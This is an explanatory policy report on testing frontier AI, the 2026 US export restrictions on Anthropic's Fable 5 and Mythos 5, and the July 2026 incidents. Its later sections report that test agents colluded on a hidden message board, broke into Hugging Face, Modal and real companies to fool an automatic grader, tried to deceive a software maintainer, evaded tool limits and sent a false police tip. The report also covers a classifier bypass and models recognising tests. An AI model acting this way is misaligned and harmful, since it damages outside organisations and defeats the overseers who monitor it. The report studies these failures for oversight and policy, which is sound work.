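At an illustrative $5 a trial, 300,000 trials would cost $1.5 million, a tenth of CAISI's funding for the year, to test for one kind of failure in one version of one model. A single failure would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need more than 470,000 trials with no second failure to establish the same bound. Even a rate of 1 in 100,000 may be too high, because a model that answers 100 million requests a day would fail 1,000 times a day.

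The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which they often don't. Suppose one real request in 1,000 is of a kind the testers never thought of, and the model fails on 5% of those. Its failure rate in use is then at least 5 in 100,000, five times the limit that 300,000 clean trials seemed to establish. Attackers make this worse by searching for requests that cause failures. The trials may also be less independent than they look. If a tester writes 300 scenarios and makes 1,000 small variations of each, and the model responds the same way to every variation of a scenario, there are effectively only 300 trials, and the limit rises to 1%.

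A tester must also recognise a failure when it happens. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of agents, told the Associated Press that older methods checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. Such a test would pass an agent that booked the right flight but made a serious mistake along the way.

The formula fails if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Car regulators found in 2015 that Volkswagen's software could detect an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to spot a test without anyone intending it, for instance from an invented company name or an unusually tidy set of files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often. If a model recognises 99%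 of its tests and behaves well in all of those, only about 3,000 of 300,000 clean trials are informative, and the bound weakens from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no evidence about its behaviour in use. Testers can disguise their tests by building them from records of real work. They can also monitor a model after release, although by then its failures affect real people.

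### How safe is safe enough

Other dangerous industries have numerical safety targets. American and European aviation rules require that a failure that would destroy an airliner be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. US nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI has no such limits, and that companies and AI-safety organisations have filled the gap with standards of their own. They take their history from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the analysis of nuclear risk. Starr proposed that nuclear power should never expose a person to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, about the level of risk people accept in ordinary life. The design target was far stricter,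 at 1 in 100 million. (The passage that Khlaaf and Myers West quote also gives this target as 0.1 deaths per million people, which is ten times higher.)

Starr made these proposals during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Khlaaf and Myers West see this as proof that competition does not excuse weak limits, and they think supporters of military AI use a supposed race with China as that excuse. They expect weak limits to produce weapons and infrastructure that fail more often and that adversaries can exploit, which would weaken the country that hurried. They also object that AI companies now both measure risks and decide how much risk is acceptable. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should measure a risk, and elected representatives and regulators should decide how much of it to accept.

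One reply is that a failure limit makes sense only for a particular system doing a particular job. An airliner's flight controls have one job, but a frontier model may write a poem and then plan a delivery route, so nobody can say in general what counts as a catastrophic failure. Khlaaf and Myers West partly agree, since they complain that developers seldom specify what a model is for. The two positions are compatible if the limit is set for each use. For example, a defence ministry could set a maximum error rate for software that identifies targets, whichever model the software contains.

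Failure limits are less helpful against misuse, because how often terrorists try to make a weapon with a model depends on the terrorists, and they will repeat whatever works. In such cases, testing what the model makes possible is more useful, as AISI and CAISI do with its safeguards removed.

Testing also cannot prove that a system meets the strictest limits. Showing that an aircraft system fails no more than once in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours without a failure. Nuclear regulators would need 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, and all the world's power reactors have run for only about 20,000, with several meltdowns. Both industries therefore calculate the risk from the known failure rates of components, the independence of backups and strict design rules. Engineers can do this because they know what each part of an aircraft is for. They don't know this about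 the parts of a neural network, so a strict limit would in practice keep frontier models out of some uses. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably welcome that, since they think established safety engineering would already rule out many military uses of AI.

Another dispute is whether to judge AI models by human error rates. By this standard, a model that makes one error in 200 is an improvement on people who make one in 100 at the same task. Khlaaf and Myers West reject the standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Their objection has merit, especially for copies of one model, which may all make the same mistake on the same day. But the human error rate is still relevant to an official who must choose between a person and a model, so it seems better to require that models at least match it than to ignore it.

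Their complaint about who decides is harder to answer. Government scientists who only measure and leave the decision to others are doing roughly what Starr had in mind, but neither country has a limit that elected representatives have debated in public. Britain has not set one, and the US threshold for dangerous cyber capabilities is classified.

### Other countries

Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies like AISI, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Many of them belong to a network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members share methods, and several national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, which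 makes it possible for them to repeat one another's tests and check the results.

Countries also make bilateral agreements. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes one from May 2026, under which the British and Australian institutes share findings and may exchange staff. Such agreements save small institutes from repeating work, but they don't give either side a right to see a company's model.

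China has no exact equivalent. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) names the Chinese AI Safety Network among the bodies that AISI inspired. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together universities and research institutes, has presented itself abroad as the country's counterpart since February 2025. Neither is a single state laboratory like AISI. Unlike AISI and CAISI, however, China's internet regulator has the power to require companies to complete a government security assessment before they offer the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion, and it has done so since August 2023. Those assessments deal largely with forbidden content, so they are a poor guide to whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

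## The US order restricting Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Unlike China's internet regulator, no US agency has a clear legal power to review an AI model before its release. In June 2026 the Trump administration began seeking such reviews by agreement. Ten days later it used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer.

### Executive Order 14409

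Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, nearly two weeks after postponing an earlier version. CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look* reports that he had worried the earlier version would hinder America's lead over China. That version would have given the government 90 days of access to a new model. The final order gives it at most 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

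The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities.
2. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides what level of capability makes a model a "covered frontier model" and, on the usual reading, which models reach it.
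3. The developer of a covered model gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early and use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The last step matters because a model that can find flaws in a bank's software can help both the bank and a thief. If the bank gets the model first, it can repair the flaws before the thief can look for them. But the 30 days are for the government, and the order sets no length for the partners' head start.

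Developers take part voluntarily. Under a final clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI models.

The process covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that there could also be gaps if major developers decline to take part or 30 days proves too short. It also says that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models would attract spies.

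### Memorandum 11 and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump issued on 5 June, covers the armed forces' and intelligence agencies' own use of AI. It requires them to adopt the newest models quickly, from several suppliers, and requires the models to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Robustness is harder to achieve than reliability because the system must also work in conditions it was not designed for. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor and correct the system.

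The memorandum does not quantify these qualities. It gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods, which they would publish only "where appropriate". It also ordered an update of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil-liberties group EPIC, objects that the memorandum supports constitutional rights and privacy only in words.

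Agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that their staff depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. This would protect a missile-defence crew from losing its software in a contract dispute. But a supplier that found a dangerous fault would need permission to fix it, which could delay the repair. Agencies must cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but can grant exceptions of up to a year.

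Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The designation bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic sued, and the case was unresolved in June. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the designation legally dubious. The dispute made it harder for Anthropic's supporters to believe that the June order was only about cybersecurity.

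### From the first letter to the lifting

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the underlying model can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable's safeguards therefore limited the public's access to that ability.

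Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing, found a way around some of these safeguards that made Fable carry out cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Their report reached the government, and at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export either model to any destination or provide it to any "foreign person" anywhere (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

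On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to exempt a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The exemption applied only to Mythos, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This sequence made some sense because the government could approve each organisation that used Mythos, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline. In his letter, as quoted by The Indian Express (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic separately offered early access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for the government's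 research. It had given the government access to models before, but it made these promises while officials were restricting its best products, so they were hardly voluntary in the ordinary sense.

### How dangerous was the weakness?

Rozenshtein relays the government's case as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown the bypass could make a cyberweapon work, and that officials imposed export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. The government's fear was plausible, because criminals or a foreign intelligence service with full access to the underlying model could search for unknown flaws in banks and power grids faster than the owners could repair them.

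Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) calls the weakness narrow and says the company had received only spoken evidence of it. The flaws Fable found were minor and already known. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight models it tested could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. The eight included OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Anthropic is right, the order did little to limit foreign attackers, since a US export rule cannot stop them from using a Chinese model.

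That comparison is the strongest evidence on either side, although Anthropic ran it and had an interest in the result. It covers only what this bypass revealed, and officials may have worried more about future ones. However, Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had together tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic could also still correct or withdraw Fable, which it could not have done with a stolen copy.

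It is unclear how much testing the government did itself. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said at a House hearing in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When pressed on who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. But CAISI's tests reportedly had little effect on the decision, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published anything that would show how much testing the government did.

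Fable relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic had deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a wide safety margin, so that a minor bypass would not expose anything harmful. Anthropic believes the reported technique only got through requests within that margin. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but the classifier also blocks more ordinary programming work.

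Such filters tend to stop far more honest users than attackers, because attackers are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 malicious ones and 9,999 harmless ones. Many of the harmless ones would come from programmers trying to make their own software safer.

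### Can using a model count as an export?

Fable's weights stayed on servers while customers sent questions and received answers over the internet. The Commerce Department still treated this as an export, relying on two features of export law.

Under the "deemed export" rule, a company in California that shows controlled technology to a visiting engineer from India is exporting it to India, even if nothing leaves the building. The rule doesn't apply to US citizens or permanent residents. The Commerce Department can also use an "is informed" letter to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

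The main dispute is whether a customer who uses a model receives any technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that deemed exports require a "release", which normally means revealing something like source code. A Fable user sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. Commerce said in 2016 that potential access alone to technology was not a release. It also said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

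Commerce could reply that a model's answers can reveal the model, because a rival can collect huge numbers of them and train its own model on them, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that it can run. Experts can, with much effort, work back from object code to something like the source, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude object code. The essay concludes that it would be inconsistent to treat a model's answers more strictly because someone might, with much effort, distil them.

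Another argument is that some answers are themselves controlled technology. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items, which may include tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, so it also covered answers that contain no controlled technology, such as helping a Canadian with a cake recipe.

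The letter's reach is another weak point, because one of the two provisions it cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet the licence requirement applied to foreigners everywhere. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It fits better but does not settle whether access to a model counts as an export.

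An order limited to model weights would have been easier to defend, because weights are the clearest case of controlled technology, but it would have been less useful. It would have applied to the foreign employees who handle the weights, and might have kept some of the people who could fix the bypass away from the model. It would not have stopped customers from using the bypass.

In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce currently lacks this power, though legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. A legal-technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide the question.

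The clause in Executive Order 14409 against mandatory licensing did not prevent the restrictions, because it limits only what that part of the order authorises and Commerce acted under a separate law. At the hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's voluntary process.

### GPT-5.6 and the complaint about unpredictable rules

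OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, faced similar but milder restrictions. Two White House offices asked the company to limit it to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI released the model to about 20 government-approved organisations on 26 June, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reports that the White House cleared a wider launch after technical tests and talks with the company.

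| Model | What the government did | Who could use it meanwhile | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Required an export licence three days after launch | Nobody | Restored on 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Required the same licence | Nobody until 26 June, then approved US organisations | None planned |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited launch | About 20 approved organisations | 9 July |

OpenAI agreed to the request but said that government control of access should not become the "long-term default", as quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The company said such control keeps the best tools from the people who defend computer systems, among others. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he disliked the idea of officials choosing his customers.

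Industry's broader complaint is that nobody could have predicted the rules. No published standard defines how serious a bypass must be before the government acts. Anthropic thinks that perfect safeguards are currently impossible, and that no company could therefore release a new model if every narrow bypass led to a recall. Politicians from both parties raised similar concerns at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, criticised government by private letter, and Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies more closely before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security.

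Customers can also suffer. Fable was unavailable for 19 days, while the outage of Amazon's cloud in October 2025 lasted less than fifteen hours. The loss of Fable probably did much less harm, since Anthropic's older models kept working and Fable had been on sale for only three days. But a hospital or bank that builds its work around one model now has to plan for a government order as well as a technical failure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

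Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe models, as long as the process is transparent and the rules apply equally to every leading developer. It has begun drafting a common scale for the severity of a bypass with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would consider how far the bypass goes beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still take, and how easily others could discover the method. According to Anthropic, the June weakness would have scored low on at least the first two criteria. Mayer Brown suggests that the government publish the technical thresholds that concern it, so that developers know before launch whether they need a licence.

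### A framework behind closed doors

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary framework had been ready by its 1 August deadline. The next day officials went through it with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The officials had no plans to publish it. The executive order requires the benchmark to be kept secret but neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework.

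Companies' models would be kept in high-security storage, with detailed logs of who used them, and officials from several agencies would share the review, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. It was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September adds that attendees at the August meeting could not photograph or scan the document, and that the final text had no process for reporting incidents to the public. That omission was conspicuous given the AI agents' break-ins in July.

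On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework. Chris McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, had already objected to governing such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Smaller developers also objected on commercial grounds, because competitors who had read the rules could design their next models to comply. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

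The White House then turned to a second voluntary arrangement. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page accord that Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an independent external auditor and an independent committee of its board. Trump called this "self-policing". On 4 October he set up a task force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

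The task force met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) on 3 December. The companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord is public, unlike the August framework, but it contains no penalties. The auditors will also start work a month before the minimum standards are due.

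### Independent assessors and public criteria

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes changes to the executive order's process. Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models pass it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision.

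A second assessor would be most useful for models near the threshold. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks, the pass mark is 60%, and a model can do 65% of all tasks of that kind. It would score below 60% by chance in about one test out of eight, and the government would wrongly leave it out. If an assessor added 100 new tasks and combined the results, the chance would fall to about one in 17. The NSA could get the same improvement by running more tasks itself, but an outsider would be more likely to notice faulty tasks or mistakes in how the testers set up the model.

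The June dispute also suggests that an assessor could help. Much of the dispute was about whether the bypass gave an attacker anything that other models did not, which a competent laboratory could have tested in a few days by giving several models the same tasks. But Liu's proposal concerns the executive order, and Commerce acted under export law, so an assessor would have helped in June only if Commerce had also been required to consult it.

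The research centres are less independent of the government than of the companies. Liu wants the Defense Department to choose them, and they already work for it under contract. The department also contains the NSA and was fighting Anthropic in court. A centre that depends on the Pentagon's money might hesitate to contradict it about Anthropic's models. The accord's auditors have the opposite problem, because the companies hire them. Using both kinds of assessor and publishing at least their main conclusions would be better than relying on either alone. But an extra review that lasted ten days would use up a third of the government's 30 days.

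Liu also proposes that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the function an organisation performs. This proposal seems easier to justify, because early access to a powerful model is valuable and the government currently helps distribute it without public rules. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use this power against companies they were in conflict with, according to Tom's Hardware. With published criteria, a rejected electricity company could at least see which requirement it had failed to meet and challenge the decision.

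Secrecy is easier to justify for the benchmark than for the criteria for choosing partners. Developers who knew the exact tasks could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities the government feared most. Neither problem arises if the government says that a partner must run critical infrastructure and be able to store a model safely. The government might also have good reason to withhold the partners' names, since spies could use a list of organisations with early access to choose targets.

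Both proposals would let developers decline to take part. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make reviews of advanced models mandatory and put the Energy Department in charge of them, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Such a law would cover the companies that decline voluntary reviews. To make the rules predictable as well, Congress would have to say when Commerce may still use a private letter to restrict a model that has passed its review.

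## AI agents that broke into real companies during tests in July 2026

Executive Order 14409 provides for reviews before a model's release, so it does not cover a model that a company keeps for its own research. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of such a model when agents running on it broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic and AISI soon found that agents in their own tests had also acted against real organisations.

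### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion the previous weekend. The company noticed it with help from AI software that sorts its security alerts. The intruder was a system of AI agents, which left a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and data it offers the public. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know whose agents they were or which model they ran on.

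Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests because these contained real attack commands. The attacking agents, by contrast, were running with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They ran on a version of GPT-5.6 and on a stronger research model that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of an inquiry by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research.

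The agents were trying to score well on ExploitGym, a test that asks an agent to use a flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that should have worked alone set up a message board to help one another, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. Within four hours they had a cheat that produced the flags, but they had concluded from the test's public documentation that the automatic grader would check how they had found each one. About 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how flags were found, so the break-in did not help them.

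Before the break-in at Hugging Face, an agent had taken control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform for AI. In late July OpenAI said that the agents had entered four accounts during the incident, each on a different outside service, and had only read two of them. The agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

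Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its systems before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI's first alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's public notice, and was about strange activity inside OpenAI. Staff connected that activity to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI had missed earlier chances to catch the problem. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, and on 4 July heavy agent traffic crashed an internal service. The leaders who handled the July crash did not know about the message board, and testing resumed after repairs.

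OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had turned on such monitoring for these tests. The claim is plausible but somewhat flattering, because OpenAI had since used lessons from the incident to improve the monitor.

### Anthropic's three cases, then four

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In each incident, the instructions said there was no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that had built the tests, had left one open.

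In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 put software online that ran on 15 outside systems, and the model then entered the systems of a security company it had not set out to attack. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped. Two of the three companies did not notice the break-ins until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the other company.

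The first search also missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found them while assembling records for an outside review by METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as severe.

### AISI's agents on the live internet

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, an agent repeatedly tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code, but the maintainer refused.

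On 28 July, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that human vigilance, not any technical barrier, had stopped several of the attempts, some narrowly.

### Why one in 47,000 says little about ordinary use

Anthropic's rate is uncertain even for its own tests, because three incidents in 141,006 runs are compatible with a true rate between about one in 230,000 and one in 16,000. That range assumes the runs were independent, which they may not have been, since the same partner built every test that went wrong. One incident involved four runs, so six runs went wrong in total, or about one in 23,500.

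The incident rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but many of those transcripts offered little opportunity for a break-in. At AISI, where every agent had internet access, one run in 12 went wrong. Some of the gap is because AISI counted failed attempts as well as successes. Anthropic has not given the most useful figure, which would be the rate among runs with an open connection and a very hard task.

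If a company's customers started a million agent sessions a day and one in 47,000 led to a break-in, agents would break into about 21 organisations daily. Nobody has reported anything close to that, and the real rate should be much lower, because customers seldom ask for a cyberattack and released models have filters. When OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym test with the instructions and software that surround its public product, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. But even a rate 100 times lower, one in 4.7 million, would mean a break-in about every five days. Ordinary agents also often have things the test agents lacked, such as permitted internet access and their user's passwords.

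Few studies directly compare agents' behaviour in tests and in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six of their models did worse in tests than in comparable real work, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved well only when they recognised a test. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose changed the results substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed them substantially in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in use. Tests may therefore show fairly well which model is safer but give the wrong failure rate for all of them.

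In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases outside of hacking tests in which Claude submitted real forms, ran commands on someone else's server, reached restricted data and evaded limits on its own tools. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the earlier ones. In one, Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee while helping a company researcher, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In another, the small model Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while practising on randomly chosen web pages. A test model also submitted 20 visa applications to the US State Department, which processed none of them, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

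### Faulty tests or faulty models

Anthropic at first blamed the test set-up, and in July called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around a model). All four incidents depended on a connection that should have been closed. In one, Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed the run with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. AISI also found mistakes in its own set-up, where some instructions led agents to conclude that the task had no permitted solution.

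The OpenAI incident fits this explanation less well. OpenAI had tested the barrier around its agents, but the agents got through it using flaws nobody knew about. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised but carried on, while others stopped for that reason. At AISI, some agents overstepped their limits even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

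Anthropic's later experiments also weakened its explanation. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, but fresh copies of the model, shown the same computer output without the earlier history, were much more likely to recognise a real system. When researchers edited the record to make the real internet more obvious, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped on its own in the original run kept attacking in most replays. In September Anthropic withdrew its claim about what the models had believed and identified two faults in them, biased reasoning and recklessness. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes the company as blaming both faults and a failure of operational security.

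Both the model and its set-up affect the risk of such incidents. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in the same set-up. OpenAI achieved its hundredfold reduction by changing the set-up. Closing the internet connection would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but it is not a general remedy, because customers connect agents to the internet on purpose. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that outside researchers also said better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents, though work on containment continues.

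A model can do all of this without having goals of its own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, and Greenblatt reports that the OpenAI agents mostly tried to fool the automatic grader and seldom seemed motivated to deceive people. The closest to an exception were some OpenAI agents that stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access for the group. Training may have encouraged the cheating. OpenAI found that one of the research model's training runs rewarded attempts to probe the test system, and that these attempts became more common during the run. Anthropic looked for a similar cause in its own training but could not identify a single one.

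### Who has to report an incident

Almost everything the public knows about these events comes from voluntary disclosure, which has had some success. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search, through which companies learned of break-ins they had missed. But the AI companies choose what to reveal and when. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions. A month later, OpenAI published 37 pages alongside 91 pages from METR and Redwood, according to Fortune (2026). METR and Redwood took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI limited them to investigating the agents' behaviour, almost entirely between 7 and 13 July, so they could not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes.

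Public logs depend on the same disclosures. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is an entry in an international incident monitor. It appeared eight days before Anthropic revealed the fourth incident and lists the three victims known at the time.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives developers five days to make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn their model was involved. A separate duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants,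 but the EU has postponed the rules for those systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or later.

The Act probably would not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion. It defines a serious incident as one that causes death or serious injury, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. Copying the answers to a test may not meet that definition. The Act also largely exempts research on models that are not yet on the market, and the main model involved was probably one of these. GPT-5.6 was on sale, so its small part in the attack might have brought the incident under the Act.

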